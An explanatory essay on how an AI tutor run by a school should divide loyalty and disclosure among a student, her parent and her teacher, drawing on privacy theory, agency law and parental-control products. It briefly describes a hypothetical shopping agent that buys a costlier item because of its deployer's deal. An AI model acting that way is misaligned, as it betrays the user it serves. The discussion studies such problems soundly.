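# Whose Agent Is an Institutional AI When Parent, Student and Teacher Want Different Things?

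## What it means for an AI to report on one person to another

An institutional AI is run by a school, clinic, employer or similar body and deals with several people whose interests differ. Examples include a tutoring program that talks with a student and then writes a summary for her teacher, a clinic's records system that a patient's parent can open, and an assistant that briefs a manager about the staff. In each case, one person supplies information, another receives an account of it, and the two may disagree about what the account should contain. Consumer chatbots mostly avoid this problem because the person who asks the question also reads the answer.

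An invented case makes the disagreement concrete. Maya is 15 and uses an AI tutor that her school provides. The log of her conversations shows four things:

- (a) her algebra has improved;
- (b) she has missed three assignments;
- (c) her parents' quarrels keep her awake;
- (d) she wants to change class because she is afraid of her teacher.

Nothing in the log indicates violence at Maya's home, talk of self-harm, mistreatment by her teacher, or any other danger. If it did, a duty to protect the child would settle most of the dispute. One of Maya's parents asks the school for everything. Her teacher wants to know what caused the missed work. Maya wants (c) and (d) to stay private.

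The parent who wants to know everything is also one of the two people who quarrel, and the teacher who wants to know the causes is the person Maya fears. Whether or not the parent realises it, they are therefore asking for Maya's account of them, and a full answer to the teacher might amount to a complaint about the teacher. Telling the teacher about the quarrels and the parent about the fear instead would not help much. It would spare each adult some embarrassment, but it would also reveal the family's private life to the school and give the parent a grievance that Maya may not want anyone to pursue.

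### Who holds which role

An agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and follows the principal's instructions. In law, the agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit rather than the agent's own or a rival's. The subject is the person the information is about. The recipient is the person who gets the summary, alert or answer. The deployer is the institution that configures the AI system and puts it to use, here Maya's school.

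AI companies have adopted part of this vocabulary. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude lists the company itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users as "principals". Maya is an end user. Her parent and teacher have no obvious place on that list if they only read the system's output, though either would become a user by typing a question into it.

One person can hold several roles. Maya is the subject of all four facts and the source of the two she wants to protect. She is also a principal if the tutor acts for her. The parent is a recipient, is a subject of (c), and may claim to be a principal, arguing that parents decide for their children. The teacher is a recipient and is a subject of (d). A teacher who also writes the tutor's instructions does part of the deployer's work.

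Current language models handle this poorly because they are built around a single user, according to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Training data normally has one slot for "the user", and training usually rewards the model on a single scale of preference. When several people take part, the software tends to merge their messages into that slot with names attached, and everyone except the dominant user becomes a source of information. Under this design, the model uses what Maya tells it to serve the adults.

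Yang and colleagues propose to treat each person as a separate principal. The agent then chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σ *wᵢ Uᵢ*(*a*), with *a* restricted to the permitted actions.

*Uᵢ* measures how well the action serves person *i*, privacy included, and *wᵢ* is the priority that person receives. A policy fixes the permitted actions by specifying whose instructions take precedence and who may see what. Suppose that telling the parent about the quarrels serves the parent and harms Maya. If the policy permits the disclosure, the result depends on the two weights. If the policy forbids it, the agent may not disclose the quarrels, however large the parent's weight is. Somebody has to set the weights and the policy, because the formula supplies neither. The formula does show why the agent is in an unusual position, since the tutor's log holds both (c) and (d), while the teacher may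 not know about the quarrels and the parent may not know about the fear.

### Records and generated summaries

When a school sends a file home, it hands over something that already exists, such as a list of grades or a note that a counsellor wrote and can explain. A language model that reports on Maya's conversations writes new text. It first selects what to include, and because it reduces weeks of chat to a paragraph, it leaves out most of the log.

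Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a Teaching Partner*, had teachers in a Washington State pilot review more than 140 summaries of student conversations. Half of the summaries needed no changes on any of five criteria. The teachers found 90% easy to understand, but only about two-thirds fully accurate and about two-thirds complete. A summary can evidently be easy to understand and still leave out something important, and a reader without the log cannot tell which summaries do. All the raters were teachers, and a student might see different omissions.

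The system may also infer things nobody said. The log records Maya's missed assignments, sleeplessness and fear, but she never told the tutor that she missed the work because she was tired or afraid. The teacher has asked for causes, and a model can easily produce one from that log. In the same pilot, Liu and colleagues found a milder error of this type in reports on individual students. Some curious students had used their conversations mainly to test what the AI could do, and the reports tended to describe them as less engaged and in need of academic support.

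Educators who think about such systems in detail seem to want separate control over what the AI infers. In *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 15 US educators to design AI support for career exploration. One wanted a timeline showing when the AI formed a judgement about a student's interests, and another wanted to check such judgements with the student. In Maya's case, checking would mean asking her whether lost sleep explains the missed work before telling anyone that it does.

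Wording also makes a difference, since the same lines of the log could be reported as "Maya has been tired lately", "Maya mentions arguments at home" or "Maya's home situation may be affecting her work". The last is the vaguest and might well alarm a teacher the most. A file stays the same however often a parent reads it, but a parent who learns from the system that Maya is tired can ask why, then whether it has to do with home, then what exactly she said. A school that approved the summary has not approved those answers, which the system writes only when somebody asks.

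None of this makes the full log safer to hand over. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which one model tutors a student and another reads the finished session and writes a report for the instructor, who does not see the chat. The eight university students who tried it were comfortable with summaries of what they had been learning. One did not want instructors to see the conversation or the number of questions asked, and another wanted immature ideas and wrong hypotheses to stay private. The six instructors valued the time saved, but some wanted to see the evidence behind the reports, and one asked for an option to inspect the details for students at risk. These wishes conflict because the details an instructor would need to check a summary are the ones some students want to keep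 private. With 14 participants, the study can't show how common these objections are.

### Contextual integrity

Blocking the sensitive facts about Maya and letting the harmless ones through is too crude a rule, and the theory of contextual integrity explains why. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) tied the protection of privacy to the norms of particular social settings. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) states the theory more fully and defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than as secrecy or a minimum of data. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the legitimate norms of its setting, such as health care, education or friendship.

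Five parameters describe a flow of information: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as in confidence, with notice, with the subject's consent or because the law requires it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that leaving out any of the five makes the analysis inconclusive. They also criticise research on language models that uses the theory's name but only protects certain types of data.

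*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) gives an example. Steve confides his struggles with his sexual orientation to his close friend Nancy, which is proper. If Nancy tells Bob, she violates Steve's privacy, although the secret is no more sensitive. Maya's remark about her parents' quarrels, fact (c), can be passed on in a similar way.

| Parameter | Maya tells the tutor | The system tells the teacher | The system tells the parent |
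|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maya and her parents | Maya and her parents | Maya and her parents, one of whom is asking |
| Sender | Maya | The AI system, on the school's behalf | The AI system, on the school's behalf |
| Recipient | The tutor, and through it the school | The teacher | A party to the quarrels |
| Information type | Sleep and family life | Family life, as a possible cause of missed work | A child's account of her parents' conduct |
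| Transmission principle | Whatever the school told her about who reads the chats | The teacher asks; Maya objects; nobody has asked the parents | The parent asks; Maya objects |

Teachers routinely learn about missed work, but they learn about trouble at home when a student or parent decides to mention it, and here neither has. The parents appear in the case mainly as people who want information, which makes it easy to overlook that they have a privacy interest too, because the quarrels are theirs. One of Nissenbaum's examples of a broken norm is someone revealing the details of a friend's troubled marriage.

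The teacher has a real need, but that alone does not make the teacher the right recipient. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) distinguish between the two in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*. In their example, a student on an online course must give her bank details to the billing office to get a refund. A fellow learner who asks for the details is not entitled to them, even though the refund is real. Maya's teacher is much more like the billing office than the fellow learner, because following up missed work is a teacher's job. But to do that job, the teacher may only need to know that Maya needs extra time, and the school counsellor may be the proper recipient for the rest.

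The parent already knows about the quarrels, so a report would reveal only that Maya lies awake because of them and has told the school's tutor. There is a serious argument for disclosure, since parents usually hear when a child sleeps badly and this parent is one of the two people who could stop the quarrels. Nissenbaum also notes that a norm may require a parent's consent in place of the subject's, but this assumes that the parent decides on the child's behalf. Here the parent would be deciding who may read an account of the parent's own behaviour.

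In their *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider distinguish three results of comparing an information flow with the norms: conformance, breach, and lacuna, where no norm covers the flow. Telling the teacher, against Maya's wishes, about the quarrels looks like a breach. Telling the parent looks more like a lacuna, since customs cover what a teacher passes on to parents, but hardly any cover a program in which a teenager confides. Breach and lacuna both call for further evaluation, first of who gains and loses, then of wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and then of the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum illustrates the purposes with medicine, where patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, and their health suffers, and she extends the reasoning to students. Even if the parent has a legal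 right to see the log, this evaluation is still needed because, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu insist, a lawful disclosure can violate a privacy norm.

Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold some data does not automatically cover what an analyst can infer from it. People may accept a shop keeping a record of their purchases and still object when it infers that they are pregnant. By the same reasoning, a rule that lets the teacher see when Maya logs in would not allow the AI to report that she sleeps badly, even if the login times made that obvious.

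Contextual integrity is better at showing how two information flows differ than at judging whether either is acceptable. The legal scholar Diamantis argued in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) that the theory's open-endedness would favour the richer and more experienced party in court. In a dispute with a 15-year-old, that party would be the school or its supplier.

### What to pass on, how to word it, and who decides

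Three choices determine what Maya's parent and teacher learn. The first is what the system passes on. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a paper on AI tutors, cites research suggesting that young people may distinguish data directly tied to learning from data that feel like surveillance. The algebra and the assignments would fall into the first group and the quarrels and the fear into the second, which is close to where Maya draws the line. The system can also share a fact in some forms, or with some people, and not others. One participant in the study by Chen and colleagues would have shown administrators a summary of a whole class but no individual student, and would have shown individual patterns to a career counsellor only if the counsellor had a formal role in helping the student choose.

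How the system words its report is also a choice, including how firmly it states a cause and whether it presents a worry as something Maya said or as a finding.

The remaining choice is who sets the rules. An instructor in the study by Ma and colleagues suggested letting students decide how much teachers see. More often the school or the teacher decides, and writing a rule down does not guarantee that the system follows it. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 middle school teachers configure their own chatbots, then compared the replies with the instructions. The replies matched the teachers' rules in 70.4% of cases and the stated purpose in 59.3%. Those instructions concerned teaching, not disclosure. If Maya's teacher configures the tutor, that teacher would also write the rule on whether the tutor tells anyone else that a student is afraid of her teacher.

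## Four answers to the question of whose agent the AI is

A tutor that hears Maya's confidences and reports to adults might act for the school that runs it, for Maya, for her parent, or for each of them within limits. There are serious arguments for all four answers. The law of agency helps in comparing them because it specifies what acting for somebody involves. Courts developed it for human representatives such as brokers and lawyers, and legal scholars disagree about whether it fits software.

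### What an agent owes a principal

US courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that does not bind them. Under its definition, someone who acts on another person's behalf is an agent only if both consent and that other person, the principal, has control over the agent. The relationship is also fiduciary, which means it carries a duty of loyalty.

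In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott says that control separates agency from other relationships of trust. A principal can give the agent new instructions during the work, and can dismiss the agent even when this breaks a contract. The parties cannot escape agency law by calling the relationship something else, and if their agreement sets up the structure of an agency, a clause denying any fiduciary duty has no effect. But many people who perform services for others are not their agents, as DeMott and Tan (2025) note in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*.

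Maya can tell the tutor to explain a problem again, but the school decides what the tutor reports and whether to keep using it. Her age does not by itself prevent her from being the tutor's principal. Under section 3.04 of the Restatement, a person can be a principal if she would have the legal capacity to do the act herself, and a 15-year-old can ask her school for a change of class.

That duty covers everything connected with the relationship. Section 8.03 forbids the agent to deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party. Section 8.05 forbids the agent to use or communicate the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's, and DeMott notes that this duty continues after the relationship ends. By contrast, Section 8.11, which Kolt (2026) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*, requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts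 that the principal would wish to have or that are material to the agent's duties.

Section 3.14 allows one agent to serve several principals, and section 3.16 lets two or more people appoint the same agent in the same matter. This becomes a problem when the principals' interests diverge, because an agent who represents both sides of a transaction breaches section 8.03 unless the principals consent. For that consent to count, section 8.06 requires the agent to act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every material fact, except those the principal already knows or does not wish to know. The consent must concern a specific act, or a type of act the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. An agent who acts for several principals in a transaction between them must also tell each one about the others and disclose any other facts that would reasonably affect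 that principal's judgement.

In *Zendejas v. Redman*, a 2016 Florida case that DeMott describes, an agent did none of this. A father had hired him to find a horse for his son, a championship rider. The agent found one but did not reveal that he was also selling it for its owner, and he withheld facts about its history. The horse proved untrainable. When the father sued, the agent argued that the law treats a principal as knowing whatever the agent knows, so the father could not claim to have relied on what the agent told him. The court rejected this argument. Maya would be in the father's position if she believed the tutor was there to help her while it was also gathering material for her teacher.

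Some courts make an exception for "ministerial" acts, which involve no judgement, discretion or skill on the additional principal's behalf. Sending a parent the list of Maya's missed assignments would probably qualify, but writing a paragraph about why she missed them would not, because deciding on the explanation requires judgement.

### How the duty to inform collides with the duty of confidence

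Suppose a human assistant did the tutor's job and had agreed to act for both Maya and her parent. The parent asks what Maya has been talking about. The assistant should report the quarrels under section 8.11, because the parent plainly wants to know, but should keep quiet under section 8.05, because Maya spoke in confidence and the parent wants the information for purposes other than Maya's.

The duty to inform in Section 8.11 covers only facts that the agent can provide without violating "a superior duty" to another person. This exception works well when one duty clearly outranks the other, as when a lawyer holds a different client's secret, but it doesn't rank the duties of an agent who owes loyalty to both people. Maya could cite it in support of silence, and the parent could reply that a daughter's confidence is not superior to a parent's need to know. Section 8.06 might make silence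 even harder to justify, since it requires an agent for both sides of a transaction to tell each side whatever would affect its judgement. But it is unclear whether that rule would apply, because a talk about lost sleep is hardly a transaction in the ordinary sense.

Either Maya or the parent could resolve the conflict. Maya could consent to the disclosure after the assistant tells her what the parent will hear and what might follow. Or the parent could agree not to be told certain kinds of things, which the law allows a principal to do. If neither agrees, the assistant cannot serve both faithfully and should give up one of the roles, preferably before Maya has said anything.

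Maya's fear of the teacher creates a similar conflict between duties to her and to the school. An assistant acting for both would have a duty to tell the school that a student is afraid of a member of staff, and a duty to Maya to keep that confidential. If the school then resisted her request to change class, it would become an adverse party, and section 8.03 would also apply.

### Whether agency law fits software

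A comment on section 1.04 of the Restatement excludes software, saying that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and can be neither principals nor agents "at present". Kolt observes that "at present" leaves room for change, and finds that legal scholars disagree. Some would treat a computer like a human agent whenever a principal uses it in the same way. Others think the resulting relationship would be unrecognisable as agency. One possible compromise is to treat agency as a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying agency law as the software becomes more autonomous.

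Kolt uses agency law only as an "analytic lens" and leaves its direct application to others. In Kolt's view, agency law identifies the right problems, but its usual remedies may fail because pay and penalties do not influence software as they influence people. Even the duty to inform becomes unclear, since it depends on what the agent knows, and researchers have no settled way to establish what a model knows. It is hard to say whether Maya's tutor could "know" why she missed her work or would only be guessing.

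Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that software is not equivalent to a human agent, but that agency law should guide its design. They describe an "agentic loyalty problem" in which an AI serves the company that deploys it instead of the user. For example, a shopper asks for an item under $500. The AI finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the company has a deal with that seller. A developer who checks only that the system is helpful and harmless may see nothing wrong, because the shopper got what she asked for, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to be loyal to the principal and to disclose whom they represent. Their examples come from online shopping, where it is obvious who the principal should be. Maya's school would have to decide who the principal is before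 it could ask for a loyal tutor.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Cheong and colleagues, argues that even this much borrowing is misleading. The companies that train, host and provide a model all impose rules on it, as do its users, so none of them can have its undivided loyalty. A model that obeyed one user without reservation would carry out illegal orders. Agency law restrains human agents through the threat of losing money, freedom or reputation, none of which software has. People who hear the word "agent" may also trust a product as if it had a legal duty to them. The paper concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company that provides the service, which would then be fully responsible for what the software does.

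The three works differ mainly on whether the language of agency clarifies or confuses. All three hold people and companies legally responsible, and none relies on penalties working directly on a model. For Maya, the useful question is on whose behalf the school and its supplier must act when they run the tutor, and all four answers can be read as answers to it.

### It acts for the institution

One answer is that the tutor is the school's agent. The school chose it, pays for it, writes its instructions and can switch it off, and the family will complain to the school if something goes wrong. If programs are instruments of the people who use them, the tutor is the school's instrument, like its grade book and email system, even if it sounds friendly. In a parallel case from Cheong and colleagues, a passenger who tells an airline's AI to book a flight for under $300 gets what she wants, but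 she is at best a third party dealing with the airline. Maya has much the same relationship to her school.

This answer also makes it hard for the school to disown the tutor. DeMott and Tan explain that when a principal deals with outsiders, the law generally treats it as knowing what its agent learned while doing its job. If a court extended this rule to software, the school could not easily claim not to know about Maya's fear once the tutor had recorded it.

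But the school's interests may be opposed to Maya's. Fact (d) is the beginning of a complaint about an employee, and a school that treats the log as its own could use it to prepare the teacher's defence. Yet Maya confided in something that behaved like her own tutor. Riedl and Desai have a similar worry about shopping, but Maya has more at stake than the shopper who loses $25, because she may have to stay in that teacher's class.

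A defender can reply that the school and the teacher are different parties. The school can forbid the tutor to tell teachers what students say about them, and have it pass such remarks to a counsellor instead. The school exists to educate Maya and has its own reasons to find out that she is afraid. The tutor can address the deception by saying at the outset that it works for the school and who may read the conversations. This does less to address the conflict of interest, because a student whose school assigns her a tutor usually cannot go elsewhere if she dislikes the terms, as a shopper can.

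### It owes loyalty to the person who confides in it

Doctors, lawyers and accountants may not use what their clients tell them against the clients' interests. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, proposed extending this duty to some online services. A fiduciary traditionally looks after another person's money or other assets and must not use them against that person. Balkin argued that personal information can be such an asset. Many online services require people to trust a company with their information, but the company owes them only what its terms of service promise, and it may reserve the right to change the terms. If the law recognised the company as an "information fiduciary", the company would have a duty not to use the information against its users, even if it had never promised this.

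On this theory, a service of any size qualifies as a fiduciary if it invites trust and creates dependence. The duties vary by service, so a search engine need not owe what a psychotherapist owes. *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin's later restatement, again bases the duty on users' vulnerability and dependence. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), by Richards and Hartzog, takes up the related proposal that those entrusted with people's data should be loyal to those people.

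These criteria fit Maya rather well. A tutor that talks with a tired teenager night after night invites more trust than a search engine does, and she depends on it more than most customers depend on a product, because she needs it for her schoolwork. The answer also explains why her objection should count even though she doesn't control the tutor. Balkin allows that the state may sometimes compel a fiduciary to disclose, but generally only for a very good reason, and nothing in Maya's log suggests the kind of danger that would justify it.

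In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen object that a company that owes loyalty to its shareholders cannot easily be loyal to its users as well. They think Balkin's model would solve few of the problems with online platforms, and that even those solutions would undermine directors' duties to shareholders, basic principles of fiduciary law, or both. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) responds to critics who find the model incompatible with the corporate law of Delaware, where many US companies are registered, and at odds with firms' self-interest. The objection about corporate law matters less for Maya, since a public school has no shareholders, although its supplier may. The objection about self-interest still applies, because a school has a reputation to protect and staff to support.

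*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief published in August 2026 by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, proposes a duty of loyalty for the developers who train the models behind AI agents and the deployers who put the agents to use. It proposes starting with sectors such as health care and finance, where duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. The brief cites this as a sign that companies can manage such conflicts in practice.

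The duty cannot fall on the software, they argue, because it has no legal personality and no assets with which to pay damages. Existing law is unlikely to impose the duty on companies either, since agency requires the principal to have direct control over the agent. Agency law is therefore only a "template", and Congress would need to legislate. The brief's model is the 1974 statute on employee retirement plans, which makes an organisation a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Developers and deployers would have at least four obligations:

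- to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions;
- to keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
- to use data from the agent's interactions only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- to obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

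The obligation about data would help Maya most, because she asked for help with algebra and a report on her sleep does not carry out that instruction. But the proposal covers only tasks that a user delegates to an agent, and a school tutor falls outside the sectors it would start with. It is also written for a single user whose interests conflict with a company's. When Maya's teacher asks the tutor for a summary, the teacher is a user too. A duty of loyalty to users would protect both of them against the supplier but would not settle which of them comes first. The comparison with medicine has the same limit. It shows that a patient can come before a hospital's owners, but the people competing with Maya for the tutor's loyalty have claims of their own.

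Enforcement would be difficult too. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect private lawsuits alone to achieve little, because users rarely see a breach and each loses only a small amount. A student who never reads the summary about her is even less able to notice a breach.

### For a minor, it serves the parent

Parents make most of the important decisions for a minor and are responsible for her welfare. A parent who doesn't know that Maya lies awake cannot take her to a doctor, ask the school for patience or stop arguing where she can hear. The parent will still be responsible for her after the school year and the supplier's contract have ended. US law on school records already gives parents access to much of what schools hold. The argument for the parent is particularly strong for fact (d), because if the school would prefer not to hear a complaint about its teacher, a parent may be the only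 adult willing to make one.

The parent, however, might be either a principal, whom the tutor must benefit, or Maya's representative, who gives instructions on her behalf while the tutor must still serve Maya. Responsibility for a child supports the role of representative much better, because parents hold their authority largely for the child's sake.

The main objection is that a representative is a poor judge of a matter in which they have a personal stake, as this parent has in the quarrels. Maya's parents are also quarrelling with each other, and only one of them has asked. A tutor that served "the parent" would have to choose between them or report to both. If they separated, her remarks to an algebra tutor could turn up in a dispute about where she should live.

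Defenders of parental authority can answer that most of what a teenager confides about home concerns her parents in some way. If every such remark disqualified parents, they would lose their authority when a child most needs an adult to act. Ordinary quarrels also do not justify a school acting without the family's knowledge. These points count against a rule that excludes parents altogether, but they are less persuasive against a narrower rule under which the parent learns that Maya is sleeping badly without learning the explanation she gave. The parent would know enough to take her to the doctor, though they might well guess the rest.

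The case for the parent is also far stronger when the child is 8 than when she is 15 and will soon make these decisions alone.

### It is an intermediary with limited, stated duties to each

The tutor could instead be a go-between, with a disclosure policy that sets out in advance what it owes each person. It might owe the teacher an accurate account of Maya's work, and the parent an honest account of her progress. It might owe Maya confidentiality about her family life, and a warning before it passed anything else on. Being the tutor's principal would not by itself entitle anyone to the whole log.

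Agency law allows such an arrangement. DeMott explains that the parties may exclude some matters from an agent's duties, giving auction houses as an example. The house sells a painting as the owner's agent, but the contract commonly lets it consult experts over the owner's objections. It may also cancel a sale if it decides in good faith that a wrong description in the catalogue could make it liable to the buyer. The owner can read these terms before handing over the painting. Similarly, Maya could decide what to tell the tutor if she knew who would hear it. The arrangement also suits a school better than loyalty to one user would, because several people have legitimate claims on the tutor. Kolt argues more broadly that AI agents should serve interests beyond those of their direct users.

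The obvious weakness is that the school would write the policy. If the school can define, narrow and revise the intermediary's duties, the intermediary looks very much like the school's agent. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI providers already use terms of service to reduce their duties, and that users of dominant platforms accept those terms without any real power to bargain. A 15-year-old has less bargaining power than most users. By the standards of agency law, a signed consent form would not necessarily protect the school. Section 8.06 requires consent to a specific act or a foreseeable type of act, after disclosure of the material facts. A form signed in September that lets the school share information to support learning would hardly cover a report in March about quarrels between the student's parents.

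The reply is that a written duty gives Maya something to hold the school to. If the tutor only acts for the school, the school can change its mind about keeping her confidences without breaking a promise. Under a stated duty, it would have to change the policy openly or admit a breach. Students and parents could also help write the policy, which would meet some of the objection. But someone still has to take responsibility when the tutor breaks its rules, and for now that can only be the school or its supplier. A school that adopts this answer therefore also has to accept the responsibility that comes with the first answer.

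### What each answer would do with the quarrels and the fear

Maya does not object to either adult hearing about the algebra or the missed assignments, and all four answers would normally allow it. The table shows what the AI would do under each answer with the two facts she wants to keep private, assuming she has not agreed to any disclosure.

| Whom the tutor acts for | (c) Parents' quarrels | (d) Fear of the teacher |
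|---|---|---|
| The institution | The school decides. It may want the teacher to know why work is missing. | The school decides. It has good reason to bypass the teacher, and some reason not to alert the parent. |
| The person who confides | Tell neither adult. | Tell neither adult, but offer to help Maya ask for a new class. |
| The parent | Tell the parent, who then decides whether the teacher may know. | Tell the parent, who then decides whether to raise it with the school. |
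| Each, within stated limits | Keep the quarrels private if the policy promised that. Say that Maya needs extra time, or is sleeping badly, if the policy allows it. | Do not tell the teacher. Offer to pass the matter to a counsellor, and tell the parent only if the policy said so in advance. |

The answers conflict most sharply when the parent asks about the quarrels, which the tutor must withhold if it is loyal to Maya and report if it serves the parent. If it serves the institution, what it should do depends on what the school decides, so two schools with identical tutors could treat Maya in opposite ways and both act within their rights as principals.

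The four answers differ less on whether the teacher should learn of the fear. A tutor loyal to Maya would not reveal it, and a sensible disclosure policy would forbid revealing it. A parent might choose to confront the teacher but would be unlikely to want software to do so first. Only a tutor acting as the institution's agent might tell the teacher.

Telling the parent about the fear is harder to judge, because Maya wants both to keep her privacy and to leave the class, and these may be incompatible. A school is unlikely to move her without asking why, so silence would protect her privacy but wouldn't help her leave. A loyal human agent would explain this to her and ask whether she would like a parent or a counsellor to make the request. But she has asked for nothing to happen about the quarrels, so a loyal agent would keep quiet about them.

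The teacher's question about why the student missed work is awkward under every answer. Even if the tutor acted for the school or the parent, it would have to warn them that any cause it named was a guess.

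## What AI tools tell parents and teachers about a student

Companies whose AI tools teenagers use differ in how much they show adults. SchoolAI, a US platform on which teachers set up chatbots for their students, lets educators read every conversation. Meta shows supervising parents a list of conversation topics. OpenAI shows parents nothing unless its reviewers see signs of serious danger. Schools deploy SchoolAI, while Meta and OpenAI deploy their own consumer chatbots, and a student's teachers normally receive nothing from either company.

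| | SchoolAI | Meta AI, with parental supervision | ChatGPT, with linked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What adults routinely see | Educators see whole conversations, live and afterwards, with summaries | Parents see up to ten topics from the last seven days, without messages | Nothing from the chats |
| Who receives alerts | Staff whom the district chooses | Supervising parents, if a chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm | The linked parent, over serious self-harm, eating disorders or a ban for violent content |
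| What the teenager is shown | Whatever the school explains | The same list of topics | The settings that the parent controls |
| Who can refuse | The district; a student can mostly just type less | The teenager, by declining or ending supervision | Either side can unlink, and the parent hears if the teenager does |
| Whom the design favours | The school | The parent, slightly | The teenager, until a reviewer sees danger |

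### Full transcripts for the school

SchoolAI's dashboard lets teachers follow students' chats during a lesson. According to SchoolAI's *Real-time visibility into every classroom*, the dashboard flags students who need help. After the session, it summarises each student's strengths and gaps and sorts the class into groups. A sample card marks one student as frustrated, a judgement about mood rather than schoolwork. According to SchoolAI's *The AI platform built with students in mind*, teachers can also review the transcripts, and the district decides who receives alerts about worrying messages.

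Maya's teacher would easily learn about the algebra and the missed assignments from such a dashboard. The teacher could also open the transcript and read that Maya is afraid of her teacher. The district might send alerts about remarks like this to a counsellor instead, but that protects Maya only if the teacher cannot open the transcript.

A good argument for letting staff read everything students type to a chatbot comes from Hanna Kemble-Mick, a school counsellor in Kansas. In *What makes an AI platform safe for K-12?*, Robinson describes a usually cheerful student who arrived one morning unwilling to speak and laid her head down. Kemble-Mick offered her a chatbot made for the students she counsels. Within minutes the girl had typed that her parents were getting divorced and that she didn't know who to talk to. The girl knew that Kemble-Mick reads these chats, and Kemble-Mick believes she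 was using the chatbot to tell her.

SchoolAI published this story to promote its product, but it is plausible, and the girl's secret is much like Maya's. The girl, however, knew who would read her message and seems to have wanted that person to read it. A student who confides in an algebra tutor late at night has not chosen to tell her teacher in the same way, even if the school explained in September that teachers can read the chats.

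### Topics without the messages

Meta's list is much coarser. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* lists 16 broad topics, such as "School", "Relationships" and "Health and Well-being". A question about a friend who is having a hard time with his siblings appears as "Relationships". The parent then sees every sub-topic under that heading, including couples, families, parenting and self-identity, whichever one the teenager asked about.

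Suppose Maya told Meta AI about the quarrels and her lost sleep. Her parent would probably see the topics "Relationships" and "Health and Well-being", which would also fit a secret boyfriend or a question about her sexuality. These broad labels keep what Maya wrote private, but a worried parent may imagine something worse than the truth. Meta's April 2026 announcement of the feature, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, says parents also see the topic when Meta AI declines to answer. A teenager might therefore get no help from the chatbot and still have to explain the question at home.

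Showing the teenager the same list helps, because Maya would know what her parent had learned and could correct a wrong guess. Meta advises parents to look at the topics with their child and ask what has been on the child's mind about them. This advice is sensible for most families but would work badly in Maya's, because the parent asking is one of the two people she is worried about. Supervision on Instagram has depended on the teenager's agreement, so she could refuse it, though a parent who pays for the phone can make refusal difficult.

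Since July 2026 Meta has also alerted parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*, an AI system picks out these chats and a person reviews each one before Meta contacts the parent. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta sends the alert. By late October the alerts covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, as ABC15's *Interactive* (2026) reported.

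### Silence until there is danger

OpenAI does not give parents access to their teenager's chats. A parent who links accounts can set quiet hours and turn off features such as voice or image generation, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. Software checks for signs of serious self-harm or violence, and trained reviewers decide whether to act. The parent learns only the kind of concern the reviewers found and the information needed to keep the teenager safe.

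OpenAI has gradually added reasons for notifying parents. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) announced notifications for self-harm only. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI added violence in July, and *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that eating disorders were added in August. Nothing in Maya's log comes close to any of these, so her parent would not get a notification.

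A teenager can link with only one parent at a time and has to accept the invitation. Maya could therefore choose which of her quarrelling parents would receive a notification. She could also unlink whenever she liked, but OpenAI would tell that parent.

Both companies say they would rather send a needless alert than miss a child in danger, but tests suggest that ChatGPT often misses such children. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media's testing group updated in October 2026, reports that no alerts arrived when testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. The testers received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that the system seems to respond more to an account's history than to the severity of a message.

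A dozen or so test accounts can't establish how often the system fails real teenagers. The result is still troubling. Under OpenAI's design, parents agree to hear nothing most of the time because they expect a warning when something is seriously wrong. A parent who counts on that warning may watch less closely than one who never linked the accounts.

### What parents, teachers and students want

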